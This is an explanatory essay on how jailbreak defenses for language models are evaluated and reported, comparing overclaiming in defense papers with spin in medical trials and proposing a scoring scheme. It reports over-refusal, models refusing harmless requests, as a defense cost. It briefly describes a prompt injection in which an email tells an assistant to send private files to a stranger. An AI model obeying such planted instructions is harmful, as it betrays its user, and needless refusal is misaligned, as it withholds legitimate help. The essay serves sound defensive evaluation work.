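# Spin and overclaiming in reports of AI jailbreak defenses

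## Jailbreak defenses and the numbers used to report them

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can produce material that their developers want to keep from users, such as instructions for building a weapon. Developers train the models to refuse such requests and add other safeguards. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block, and a *defense* is any measure against jailbreaks or related attacks. Companies and academic researchers publish defenses with figures for how well they work, and other researchers, customers, journalists and governments act on those figures. Medical researchers have long studied *spin*, which is reporting that makes a treatment look better than the trial data support, and reports on jailbreak defenses can have the same fault.

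### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

NIST (2025), the US government's standards agency, defines a jailbreak as an attack by the system's own user to get around restrictions on the model's output. It gives two broad reasons why jailbreaks work. A model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and a skilled user can exploit this. A user can also put a request in a form that the model understands but that its safety training did not cover.

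A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions, hidden in material a model reads, that turns the model against its user's wishes. For example, someone might ask an AI assistant to summarize the day's email, and one message might tell the assistant to send private files to a stranger. The assistant may obey, because a language model receives instructions and reading material through the same channel and can't reliably tell them apart. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prompt injections, in which an outsider works against the user, from jailbreaks, in which the user works against the model's designer. A jailbreak usually produces content that is dangerous to the public, while an injection harms a particular person by leaking their data or deleting their files.

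Others distinguish jailbreaks from injections differently. Specialists call the email case *indirect* injection and also recognize a direct kind, in which the user's own input overrides an application's instructions. *SoK* (2026), a survey of injection attacks, defines a jailbreak by its goal and target and an injection by how it works. By these definitions, a customer who persuades a support bot to recommend a competitor has carried out an injection but not a jailbreak, because the attack breaks only the application's rules. In a January 2024 blog note, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Willison complained that an earlier edition of the NIST document had wrongly classified jailbreaking as prompt injection. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) still describes jailbreaks as a common form of prompt injection.

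Documents for a wider audience also blur the difference between jailbreaks and prompt injections. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, describe injections as "specific inputs designed to circumvent safeguards", which fits jailbreaks equally well. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that people often conflate the two. The distinction matters because a low success rate for one kind of attack is no evidence about the other, and readers told only that a model "resists attacks" can't tell which kind the testers tried.

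### How the main defenses work

The easiest defense to add is a protective prompt, which requires no retraining. An application's developer normally places instructions, called the *system prompt*, ahead of whatever the user types. A protective prompt adds warnings there, marks which parts of the text the model should trust, or repeats the user's request after any untrusted material so that the model still follows it. But an attacker can write instructions to counter these, because the protection also consists of instructions.

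A second approach changes the model. In *adversarial training*, developers collect or construct attacks and train the model to refuse them, hoping it will generalize to attacks it hasn't seen. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science for policymakers, developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so attackers look for new attacks and developers update the model in response.

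Filters check the requests sent to a model, its answers, or both, without changing the model itself. The filter is usually a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that sorts text into safe and unsafe. When it flags a request or an answer, the user usually gets a stock refusal. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a different approach, in which requests blocked by the filters on the company's Claude Fable 5 model go to a less capable model. A filter is easy to add to an existing product, but it is also a model, and attackers can fool it.

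Other defenses reword the user's input before the model sees it, or intervene while the model is generating its answer. Luo and Han count six stages at which a developer can act, from choosing the training data to a final check of the finished conversation. Many companies combine several defenses, a strategy known as *defense in depth*. This is appealing because if each of two filters misses one attack in ten, the pair will miss only one in a hundred, provided their misses are unrelated. NIST warns that they may well be related, because a detection system can fail on the same inputs as the model it monitors. A success rate for a layered system therefore applies to the system as a whole and can't be calculated by multiplying the rates of its parts.

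### From a list of requests to a percentage

Suppose a team has built a filter and wants to know whether it stops jailbreaks. The team first needs harmful requests, which it usually takes from a *benchmark*, a published list that other teams also use. One benchmark, JBB-Behaviors, has 100 entries. An attack then turns each request into an input that might get past the safeguards. The team sends these inputs to the model with and without the filter, keeping everything else the same. A *judge* then labels each response as a successful or failed attack. The judge may be a person, a list of words that usually signal a refusal, a classifier, or another AI model instructed on what counts as a success.

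What comes out is the *attack success rate*, or ASR:

ASR = (requests for which the judge counts a success) ÷ (all requests on the list)

If the judge counts 60 successes out of 100 on the unfiltered model and 6 out of 100 on the filtered one, the attack success rate (ASR) falls from 60% to 6%. That result is for one filter, model, judge, attack and list of requests, and it may change if any of them changes. The ASR also doesn't measure whether the responses the judge counted as successes would really help a criminal.

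Attackers seldom give up after one try, so many tests allow several tries per request, and the team must also decide how to combine the results. One method Luo and Han describe is to average over all tries. Another is to count a request as broken if any try succeeds. Both figures are called the attack success rate. Suppose a test makes ten tries at each of 100 requests, and 50 of the 1,000 tries succeed. The average is 5%. The second method gives 50% if the successes fall on 50 different requests, but 5% if they all fall on the same five.

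The *attempt budget* is the number of tries and the amount of computing an attacker gets. If each try succeeds with probability *p* and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) calculates that an attacker with a 1% chance per try has about a 60% chance of succeeding within 90 tries and about a 98% chance within 400, against the same defense. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from their failures and some requests are harder to unlock than others, but more tries still raise the chance of success wherever repeated tries have some chance of working.

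*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the standard ASR formula counts every success equally, whether the attacker used one query or the entire query budget. It proposes a score that discounts successes according to the number of extra steps they took. This difference matters a lot to someone running a public service, because an attacker who needs hundreds of queries gives the operator time to notice.

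It also matters whether the attack was made for the defense being tested. A *static attack* comes from a fixed list written without that defense in mind. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against it, for example by watching which inputs get through and revising the rest. Adaptive attackers may be people or programs, and they may know a great deal about the system or see only its answers. *Red teaming* is an organized effort by people or programs to break a system in order to test it, sometimes for weeks. Reports of red teaming often give no ASR. The developer may instead give the hours that testers spent and add that nobody found a *universal jailbreak*, one method that unlocks a wide range of blocked answers. NIST cautions that current evaluations may underestimate what attackers with more time, resources or luck could find.

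### What a defense costs

A program that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero, but it is useless. The test described so far does not distinguish such a program from an excellent defense, so it must also include harmless requests. *Over-refusal* is the refusal of harmless requests, and it tends to happen when a harmless request looks like a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to "kill a python process", meaning to stop a running program.

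To measure over-refusal, testers send the defended model a set of safe prompts and report the share it refuses. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) includes partial refusals in that share. Like the ASR, this figure needs a baseline. In an illustration from *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026), a model refuses 99% of harmless encoded prompts. That would be very bad if it refused only 10% of the same prompts in plain text, but unremarkable if it already refused 95% of them. The choice of safe prompts also matters, because a set full of borderline questions will produce more refusals than ordinary conversation does.

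A developer who adjusts a classifier to catch more attacks will also block more innocent requests, which is called over-refusal. Anthropic calls the additional blocking of probably harmless requests a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Almost any developer could lower its attack success rate (ASR) this way, so the ASR means little without the over-refusal rate. Anthropic reported both for coding requests in the system card for Sonnet 5, the document that describes its tests of that model. Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests more reliably than its predecessor but also had a higher rate of over-refusal.

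Defenses also require extra computation. A filter has to read every conversation, and nearly all conversations are innocent. Some defenses need even more computation. One family runs the model on several altered copies of each prompt and combines the answers, so the computation grows with the number of copies. Users notice this as delay, which Luo and Han measure as the difference in average response time with and without the defense. They also add up the size of the models that a defense needs, since these take up memory, and check whether the quality of ordinary answers drops, which can happen without any refusal.

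*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters for Anthropic's Claude models, has a table showing computing overhead, the rate at which testers discovered serious vulnerabilities, and the share of real user traffic that the system refused, so readers can see the tradeoff between them. The overhead is relative to the previous generation of filters, so readers can't tell from it how much computing the new filters add to an unguarded model. The share of refused traffic includes requests that the system was right to refuse, so mistaken refusals make up at most that share of all traffic.

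### How a result reaches the public

Few people who rely on a defense result have run the test, and many have not read the paper that reports it. The paper gives the fullest account, including the list of requests, the attacks, the judge and the budget, and other researchers depend on it when they choose a defense to build on or attack. Its abstract has room for perhaps two or three numbers, and readers scanning dozens of papers may read no further. If a company backs the work, it also publishes an announcement or a system card, which customers and officials are more likely to read than the paper. Journalists write from the announcement. A chatbot or search engine may then condense any of these texts into a few sentences for someone who may not know which text the answer came from. The text gets shorter at nearly every step, and the shorter versions tend to keep a figure such as "ASR fell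 to 6%" but leave out the attacker, the budget and the refusal rate.

Bengio and colleagues' report for policymakers includes a chart of injection success rates whose source line names a research paper "cited in" an Anthropic document, so the numbers had passed through a company before they reached the report. The caption keeps the essential conditions: developers reported the rates themselves, and each rate counts successes within ten attempts. The highlights at the front of the report also mention the ten attempts, but they refer to attackers who "bypass safeguards" in general.

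News stories do not always omit a defense's drawbacks. When Anthropic described Fable 5's filters in a July 2026 post, the technology news site IT Brief repeated the company's point that the wider safety margin would block some harmless prompts. Readers have a harder time judging a disputed attack. In June 2026, SecurityWeek reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published a claimed jailbreak of Fable 5, with screenshots. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the post did not demonstrate a jailbreak of the model's safety systems, because a true one would have to get past its core safeguards. The hacker and the company were using different definitions of a jailbreak, and readers of the story had no test result to help them choose between the two.

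Governments rely on such claims too. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models from all customers to comply. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak the model. The claim came from a report by Amazon researchers. Anthropic maintained that the technique was narrow and that other available models could find the same software flaws. It also trained a new classifier to block the technique, though this classifier flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter, wrote in its account of the episode that developers have no agreed standard for which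 jailbreaks to deal with first, and governments have none for when to act.

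## What counts as spin

Many later studies of spin start from the definition in *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (Boutron, Dutton and colleagues, 2010). The paper defines spin as "specific reporting strategies, whatever their motive" that present an experimental treatment as beneficial although the trial found no statistically significant difference on its primary outcome, or that distract readers from that result. In a *randomized trial*, researchers assign patients by chance to the treatment or to a comparison group. The *primary outcome* is the one measure researchers choose before the study starts to judge its success. A difference between the groups is *statistically significant* if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time.

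Boutron and colleagues screened 616 reports of randomized trials published in December 2006 and kept the 72 that had a clearly identified primary outcome and no statistically significant difference on it. Such a trial has not shown that the treatment works, so authors who present it as effective contradict their own main result. Two readers appraised each report using a standard, pilot-tested form.

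Spin appeared in 18% of the titles, 38% of the abstracts' results sections and 58% of their conclusions. In the main text, the rates were 29% for the results, 43% for the discussion and 50% for the conclusions. Spin was more common where authors interpreted their numbers than where they listed them. The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval for abstract conclusions runs from 46% to 70%. The rates apply only to medical trials that missed their primary outcome, whose authors had the most reason to spin their results.

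### The strategies

Suppose a trial compares a new dressing for leg ulcers with the standard one, and about as many ulcers heal in each group. The authors can still draw attention to another comparison that reached significance. They might report that ulcers under the new dressing shrank over twelve weeks and leave out that the others shrank as much. They might lead with a secondary outcome such as pain, a subgroup such as patients with diabetes, or an analysis of only those patients who followed the treatment as instructed. *“Spin” in wound care research* (Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues, 2013) applied the 2010 scheme to 28 real trials of wound treatments. In seven, the authors focused on a significant subgroup when they presented their results.

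Authors can also treat the lack of a significant difference as proof that two treatments are equally good or equally safe, but a small study can easily miss a real difference. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies* (Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a study of 352 heart-valve patients whose authors called mortality "statistically similar" in two groups. After 20 years, 69% of the patients with mechanical valves were alive, against 57% of those with biological valves. The confidence interval ran from a 21% lower to an 86% higher risk of death in one group than in the other.

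The bluntest strategy is to emphasize a benefit even though the primary outcome showed none, whether or not the paper admits this. In another of Lazarus and colleagues' examples, a study of 66 patients reported that automated resuscitation "resulted in a higher rate of survival" to hospital than ordinary resuscitation. The odds of survival were 1.69 times as high, but the confidence interval ran from 0.79 to 3.63, so automated resuscitation may have lowered them.

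### How common spin is

Chiu, Grundy and Bero (2017), in *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature*, collected 35 reports on spin from across medicine. The median rate of spin in trial abstracts was 57%, with a range from 10% in a sample of lung cancer trials to 84% in a sample of non-randomized studies. For randomized trials that missed their primary outcome, the range was 40% to 68%. Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster (2026), in *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models*, give a similar range of 47% to 71% for trials that failed to confirm their hypothesis.

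Rates of spin vary even more in other kinds of study. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* reports spin in 9 of 114 abstracts (8%), while *Spin and reporting quality in systematic reviews of nonrandomized studies*, on restorative dentistry, reports a rate of 92%. In *Ninety‐Seven Percent of Trials Investigating Robotic Interventions in Physiotherapy Contained Abstract Spin*, Tier, Verveer and colleagues (2026) found spin in nearly all of 160 abstracts.

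Part of this spread comes from the checklists. Tier and colleagues counted it as spin when an abstract didn't mention adverse events, and 90% of abstracts didn't. When a trial named no primary outcome, they treated every outcome as primary, though few abstracts have room to report as many as twenty. They concede that they may have been too strict. Chiu and colleagues found that 23 research teams had written their own form for detecting spin and that only 11 had tested theirs for reliability or in a pilot. Comparing a rate of 97% from one checklist with 58% from another therefore doesn't show that robotics researchers spin more than others.

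Chiu and colleagues pooled seven reports, covering 1,110 studies, and found no clear difference in spin between industry-funded studies and others. The industry-funded studies were 1.08 times as likely to contain spin, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.34. The only factor that several reports linked to spin was a disappointing primary outcome.

### Studies without a primary outcome or a public plan

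The 2010 method requires a primary outcome, and Lockyer and colleagues found that 43 of 132 wound trials had not specified one. For these, they instead counted the outcomes in the main text and in the abstract and noted which were significant. The main texts had a median of nine outcomes and the abstracts three. Authors claimed a benefit in 86% of the abstracts. At least one nonsignificant result appeared in 74% of the main texts but in only 28% of the abstracts. Some of that gap would arise even if authors chose outcomes for their abstracts at random, since three results offer fewer chances than nine to include a nonsignificant one. The comparison suggests authors picked their best results, but it doesn't measure how much they did so.

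Lazarus and colleagues examined 128 abstracts of studies that had not randomly assigned patients to treatments. Such studies can show that a treatment and a recovery went together, but seldom that one caused the other. They found some form of spin in 84% of the abstracts. The most common form, in 53%, was causal language. For example, one team credited an antiviral drug with "complete resolution" of an eye disease after a before-and-after study of ten patients. The classification divides spin into misleading reporting, misleading interpretation and inadequate extrapolation. Inadequate extrapolation means applying a result to people, treatments or outcomes that the study did not test, or recommending a treatment on too little evidence.

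Of all medical research, studies of machine-learning models that predict illness are the most similar to studies of jailbreak defenses, because both test a program on a dataset and report a score. *Systematic review finds "Spin" practices and poor reporting standards* (2023) covers 152 such medical studies. In 21 abstracts, the researchers recommended their model for daily practice. In 20 of those cases, they had done no external validation, which tests a model on patients whose data was not used to build it.

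In *Overinterpretation of findings in machine learning prediction model studies in oncology*, Dhiman, Ma and colleagues (2023) found no protocol, published or unpublished, for any of the 62 cancer studies they examined. They therefore compared each paper's methods section with its results section and found mismatches in 15 papers. Most of these teams had added analyses not described in their methods. One team had planned five algorithms and reported two, and another reported only the "most robust" of its four models.

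### Fraud, error, hype and weak design

Unlike fraud, which involves inventing or altering data, spin can occur in a paper whose data are correct and may even be printed in full a few pages after the misleading sentence. Some spin is deliberate. Chiu and colleagues cite a study of internal drug-company documents, including an email in which someone asked how to present an unflattering analysis and "make it sound better than it looks on the graphs". But readers of a published paper can't see such emails, so a definition that required intent would be nearly useless to them. Boutron and Ravaud (2018), in *Misrepresentation and distortion of research in biomedical literature*, accordingly include both intentional and unintentional reporting in their definition.

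Errors differ from spin because they make the reported number wrong. If a bug in the judge's software miscounts successful attacks, the team can publish a corrected rate. Spin is a misleading description of a number that may be correct. The two can overlap, as when a researcher sincerely misreads a nonsignificant result as proof of a benefit.

Lazarus and colleagues classify hype, the use of enthusiastic words such as "excellent", as one form of spin, and found it in 26% of abstracts. An abstract in sober language can mislead just as much if its author leaves out the outcome that failed.

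A weak test is not spin either. Someone who tests a filter on thirty easy attacks and writes that it stopped thirty easy attacks has learned little but has reported it fairly. *SPIN-PM*, a framework for finding spin in studies of prediction models, advises readers to judge the quality of a study with a separate instrument (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2024). Chiu and colleagues also distinguish spin from *outcome reporting bias*, in which researchers leave a planned outcome out of the paper, an omission that readers can detect only if they have the original plan.

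### Carrying the method over to defense papers

The medical method assumes that researchers named their main measure in advance. This part of the method does not transfer to jailbreak defenses, because researchers who publish them rarely name a primary outcome or register a plan. The attack success rate (ASR) does not serve as a default primary outcome either, because widely used automated judges define success differently, according to *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026). Without a plan, readers cannot know how many attacks, judges or versions of the defense a team tried before choosing which to report.

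A reader can still compare the abstract with the rest of the paper, as Lockyer's and Dhiman's teams did. Machine-learning researchers already accept this standard in principle. NeurIPS, a major conference, has authors fill in a checklist, reproduced in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which says that claims should "match theoretical and experimental results" and reflect how far the results can be expected to generalize. *RIGOURATE* (2026) presents a program that scores machine-learning papers by comparing claims in the abstract and introduction with evidence from the remaining pages. Its premise is that such claims are seldom false outright but often go beyond the evidence.

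The 2010 study also covered only trials that failed to show a benefit, whereas a typical defense paper reports a large fall in the ASR, so its spin will usually be about how large the benefit is or how widely it applies. *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials* has already adapted the 2010 criteria to trials with significant results. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025) warns that spin can take many more forms in software engineering than the medical studies assume.

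Statistical tests are less helpful for identifying spin here than in medicine. *Position* (2026) concludes that most comparisons between top machine-learning models lack the statistical support that "state-of-the-art" implies, and recommends plainer wording such as "ranks first on this benchmark". *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* advises readers to treat differences in ASR as descriptive only, unless the researchers explain how they selected the requests and report how much the rates vary between complete runs.

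Two other features of clinical trials have close counterparts in tests of jailbreak defenses. A defense team can send the same requests to the same model with and without the filter, which isolates the filter's effect better than most non-randomized medical studies isolate a drug's. So "the filter reduced successful attacks" is a fair causal claim about those attacks. Over-refusal corresponds to a drug's side effects, so leaving it out of the abstract is like leaving out adverse events.

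Extrapolation matters more in a defense paper than in most reports of clinical trials, because attackers study a defense and change their methods. A result on a fixed list of attacks is therefore a poor guide to later attacks. Most diseases, apart from infections that evolve resistance, don't change in response to a new drug, so doctors can often expect future patients to respond roughly as the trial's patients did.

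Spin can also make a defense look worse than it is. Andaur Navarro and colleagues count it as spin when researchers play down an existing model's performance to justify building their own, and someone publishing an attack or a rival defense has a similar motive. Conversely, a developer may unfairly dismiss evidence that a defense has failed. *Press Releases Issued by Supplements Industry Organisations and Non-Industry Organisations* calls the medical equivalent "denigratory" spin, which means unduly dismissing evidence that a treatment is useless or harmful.

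### The charge that spin only means disagreement

A researcher accused of spin might object that the word only means "I disagree with your conclusion". People may disagree, for example, about whether to call a defense robust if it beats every earlier one but attackers can still break it. People who measure spin partly agree with this objection. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* acknowledges that some optimistic language may be genuine clinical interpretation, and the dentistry review calls the identification of spin "inherently subjective".

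The robotics study has data on this objection. Two raters scored each abstract independently, and Tier and colleagues measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. The raters agreed much more on whether something was missing than on tone. Kappa was 0.78 for whether the abstract mentioned adverse events, but only 0.35 for whether the authors had interpreted nonsignificant results too enthusiastically and 0.28 for whether they had recommended a treatment without a worthwhile effect.

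The best reply comes from Andaur Navarro and colleagues. Under their method, a reader first marks a passage that may be spin, then must confirm that it doesn't match the design or findings in the same manuscript. If the paper doesn't contain enough information to confirm this, the reader may record only a *facilitator* of spin, a reporting practice that forces readers to make assumptions. Andaur Navarro and colleagues put selective reporting in this weaker class because prediction studies usually have no public protocol to compare with the paper.

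Under this rule, a reader must score an abstract as spin if a result in the paper contradicts it, and can't otherwise, whatever they think of the defense. This still takes some judgment, since someone has to decide whether a 20% success rate contradicts the word "robust". Andaur Navarro and colleagues accept that their assessments remain partly subjective. But readers who disagree are then disagreeing about a specific word and number, which anyone can look up in the paper.

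### A coding scheme for defense abstracts

Even deciding whether two descriptions refer to the same outcome requires rules. Ajdovec and colleagues asked small language models whether the outcome in a trial report matched the planned one. By majority vote, three models were right on 90% of 2,496 pairs, though answering "different" every time would have been right on about 79%. The human annotator had accepted "glycaemic control" as a match for a specific blood-sugar measure, although it is a broader term. A defense abstract that similarly broadens "success of static attacks" to "attack success" can hide the fact that the result covers only static attacks.

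The scheme below adapts the medical checklists to defense papers. Two readers each read the abstract and the full paper, and separately score every item as spin, gap or neither. To score an item as spin, a reader must quote the misleading words or note the omission, and cite a less favorable fact from the paper. A gap is missing information where nothing in the paper shows that the omission makes the work look better, similar to a facilitator in SPIN-PM.

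| Item | Score as spin | Score as a gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weaker results | The abstract omits a result at least 10 percentage points worse than the one it gives for the same benefit | The methods section describes a test whose result the paper never gives |
| 2. Size of the gain | The figure in the abstract is better than the paper's data | The figure is correct, but the abstract gives a relative reduction without the starting and final rates |
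| 3. Test conditions | The abstract describes a harder test than the one in the paper | The abstract omits the kind of attack, the attempt budget or the judge |
| 4. Breadth of the claim | The abstract has a general claim such as "robust" or "secure", but some attack in the paper still succeeds on at least 10% of requests | The abstract has a general claim that the team did not test |
| 5. Costs | The paper shows more over-refusal, delay or computing, and the abstract omits it | The team measured no costs |
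| 6. Uncertainty | The abstract presents a difference as certain, but the paper's own intervals or repeated runs leave it in doubt | The abstract has neither an interval nor the number of requests |
| 7. Recommendation | The authors call the defense ready for use without testing it on data they had not used to develop it | The paper leaves unclear whether the test data were separate |

Both cutoffs of 10 are arbitrary, and other values would be defensible, but the readers must choose the values before they start. Similarly, when trials did not state the smallest effect worth having, Tier and colleagues set it at 15% of the measurement scale. They also recommend steps that apply here, including splitting compound items, practicing on examples that include an unfavorable result, and agreeing in advance on what counts as a recommendation, because their raters had disagreed about wording such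 as "seems promising". Some raters also confused "negative" results, which favored the comparison treatment, with nonsignificant ones.

Readers should report the seven scores separately rather than add them up, because one bad result can count under two items and omitting a sample size is less serious than omitting a failure. Andaur Navarro and colleagues likewise stress that their framework is not a scoring tool.

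### The scheme applied to an invented abstract

The abstract of an invented paper reads, "our defense cuts attack success by 95% and gives robust protection". In the paper's results, static attacks succeeded on 80 of 200 harmful requests without the defense and on 4 with it. Adaptive attacks, which the testers tuned against the defense, succeeded on 180 of 200 requests without it and on 120 with it. Over-refusal rose from 3% to 9%.

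The 95% reduction is correct for static attacks, whose success rate fell from 40% to 2%. For adaptive attacks, the rate fell from 90% to 60%, a relative reduction of only a third, and the abstract omits this result. With the defense in place, adaptive attacks succeeded 58 percentage points more often than static ones, so the item on weaker results counts as spin. The claim of "robust protection" is also spin because it is too broad for a defense that adaptive attackers still beat on 120 of 200 requests. The third case of spin is the abstract's failure to mention that over-refusal tripled.

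The size of the gain scores only as a gap, because the percentage is accurate but readers can't tell from it that the rate started at 40%. The abstract also omits the kind of attack, the attempt budget, the judge and the number of requests, so test conditions and uncertainty are gaps as well. Treating the requests as a random sample gives 95% intervals of roughly 1% to 5% for static attacks and 53% to 67% for adaptive ones, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference. The last item scores as neither spin nor a gap, because "gives robust protection" may sound like an endorsement but doesn't tell anyone to use the defense. Readers who had agreed on that test beforehand should reach the same score.

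The invented team might object that it meant "robust" compared with earlier defenses, all of which did worse than 60%. That could be a good point, but the paper would need to include the comparison and the abstract would need to mention it. Lack of space is a weaker excuse, since the team could have reported the results in 37 words instead of 11: "In tests on 200 requests, our defense cut the success rate of static attacks from 40% to 2% and that of adaptive attacks from 90% to 60%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 3% to 9%." This version still omits the judge and the attempt budget, which would count as a gap under the scheme, but none of the seven items would score as spin.

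## Relative and absolute reductions

Let *p*₀ be the attack success rate without a defense and *p*₁ the rate with it. Researchers can express the fall from one to the other in two ways:

absolute reduction = *p*₀ − *p*₁

relative reduction = (*p*₀ − *p*₁) ÷ *p*₀

A filter that cuts the attack success rate (ASR) from 80% to 8% achieves a relative reduction of 90% and an absolute reduction of 72 percentage points. One that cuts it from 1% to 0.1% achieves the same relative reduction, but the absolute reduction is only 0.9 points. Out of 1,000 attacks like those in the test, the first filter stops 720 that would have succeeded and the second stops nine. An abstract that mentions only "a 90% reduction" could describe either filter.

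Doctors also use the *number needed to treat*, which is 1 divided by the absolute reduction. Cochrane's *Using different statistical formats for presenting health information*, a 2011 review by Akl and colleagues, gives the example of an osteoporosis drug that lowers the three-year risk of a hip fracture from 10% to 5%. The relative reduction is 50% and the absolute reduction is 5 percentage points, so 20 people must take the drug for one of them to avoid a fracture.

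Relative figures spread easily. *Misleading communication of risk* (Gigerenzer, Wegwarth and Feufel, 2010) traces one from the abstracts of two reviews, which reported that mammography reduced breast cancer deaths by 24% and 21%, to pamphlets and websites that promised women a 20% or 25% reduction. In absolute terms, according to Straight Statistics' *Mismatched Framing*, deaths fall from about 5 in 1,000 women to about 4.

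### How the format affects readers

Akl and colleagues reviewed 35 studies in which health professionals or members of the public read the same information in different formats. On average, people perceived a benefit as 0.41 standard deviations larger (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.79) when they read the relative reduction instead of the absolute one. They also found the relative reduction 0.66 standard deviations more persuasive (0.51 to 0.81), but understood the two formats about equally well. None of the studies measured what people did afterward or included policymakers.

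Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, cite an earlier experiment in which 57% of patients chose a medicine when they read its benefit in relative terms, but only 15% when they read it in absolute terms. Their own experiment used a live BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. One version said that eating mushrooms lowered the risk by 50%, and the other that it lowered the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. Readers of the first version had to guess the two risks. Their median guesses of 17 and 9 were close to the true figures, but individual guesses varied widely, with a median error of 11 points for the higher risk. Readers of the second version had a median error of zero, though they only had to remember the numbers.

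Farmer and colleagues warn that the median guess might be much less accurate for an obscure risk. The starting rate in a jailbreak test is very obscure because it depends on which prompts the testers chose, and readers have no everyday experience to base a guess on.

Readers can misinterpret absolute numbers too. Nadanovsky, Oliveira and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized trial of dentists’ understanding*, told one group of dentists that 4 in 100 patients with gum disease would lose several teeth without treatment and 3 in 100 would with it. The treatment therefore helps 1 patient in 100, but many of the dentists put the number at 97. They counted every treated patient who kept their teeth, including the 96 who would have kept them anyway. Dentists who read relative reductions rated the treatment as less effective than those who read absolute numbers did, which is the opposite of the average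 result in Akl's review.

Writers can also describe either the bad outcome or the good one. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better than talking about change in risk*, 68% of general practitioners said they would take a drug that halved their risk of cardiovascular death over ten years. Only 18% said they would take one that raised their chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%, though the benefit is the same. Likewise, a defense that "halves successful jailbreaks" may raise the share of failed attempts from 98% to 99%.

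### Benefits and harms on different scales

*Mismatched framing* means giving benefits in relative terms and harms in absolute ones, which makes the benefits look larger and the harms smaller. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Duo writes about how health statistics can mislead* (2009) quotes an example about tamoxifen, a drug that can prevent breast cancer. Women taking it had "about 49% fewer diagnoses of breast cancer", while their annual rate of uterine cancer was 30 per 10,000, compared with 8 per 10,000 on placebo, a relative increase of 275%.

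Straight Statistics describes a leaflet that told women hormone replacement therapy cut colon cancer by 50% but raised breast cancer by six in a thousand. The therapy would have caused breast cancer in more women than it spared from colon cancer, but most readers would conclude that the benefit was greater. This kind of framing is common even in leading medical journals, where one in three studies that reported both benefits and harms used different measures for them, according to preliminary results in *Improving depiction of benefits and harms*.

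### Two meanings of "95%" in one jailbreak test

Anthropic has described one of its results as both a relative and an absolute reduction. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduced filters trained on examples that an AI model writes from a list of rules about permitted and forbidden content. The team added two of these filters to Claude 3.5 Sonnet to block help with chemical weapons, one to check requests and the other to check answers. They then automatically generated jailbreaks for ten forbidden questions by combining known tricks such as ciphers, translation and rewording.

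Anthropic's February 2025 announcement reports a test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 86% of the time against Claude with only its ordinary safety training and 4.4% of the time once filters were added. The absolute reduction is 86 − 4.4 = 81.6 percentage points, and the relative reduction is 81.6 ÷ 86 = 94.9%. The share of attempts that failed against the model with filters is a third figure, 100 − 4.4 = 95.6%.

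In the 2025 announcement, Anthropic used the third figure, writing that "over 95% of jailbreak attempts were refused". Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, from January 2026, gives the relative reduction, reporting that the same filters had blocked "95% of attacks that might otherwise bypass Claude's built-in safety training".

The 2025 figure measures how often these attacks fail against the whole system, including the 14 in 100 that Claude stopped without help. The 2026 figure measures what the filters add, which is stopping about 82 of every 86 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Crediting the filters with all 95.6% repeats the dentists' mistake. The two figures are close only because most of the attacks worked on the unguarded model. If a filter cut the ASR from 10% to 5%, 95% of attempts would fail, but the relative reduction would be just 50%.

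Neither of Anthropic's sentences is misleading, because each describes its figure correctly and appears beside both success rates. But when someone repeats "blocks 95% of jailbreaks" without the rates, readers can't tell which figure it is.

The team also raised the 86% starting rate by removing prompts that failed to get a harmful answer even from a version of the model without safety training. This is sensible, because a prompt that works on no model can't show whether a filter helps. If the team had kept one useless prompt for every working one, the rates would have been 43% and 2.2%. The absolute reduction would have halved to 40.8 points, while the relative reduction would still have been 94.9%. This is a good reason to report the relative reduction as well as the two rates when judging what a filter adds.

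Sharma and colleagues also tested an earlier version of the filters on a sample of prompts written by human red teamers. The ASR fell from about 14% to 0.5%, a relative reduction of 96% but an absolute reduction of only 13.5 points. The relative reduction is close to that in the automated test, but this may be a coincidence, because the filters, forbidden topics and prompts all differed. The filter on requests alone lowered the ASR to 2%. Adding the filter on answers removed three-quarters of the remaining successes, which lowered the ASR by another 1.5 points.

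The 4.4% figure is less certain than a test of 10,000 prompts would suggest. The paper describes a smaller set of 5,681 attempts that used tricks the filters weren't trained on. With either number, sampling error alone would be about half a percentage point, but all the prompts came from the same ten questions, so the result might differ by more than that for other questions.

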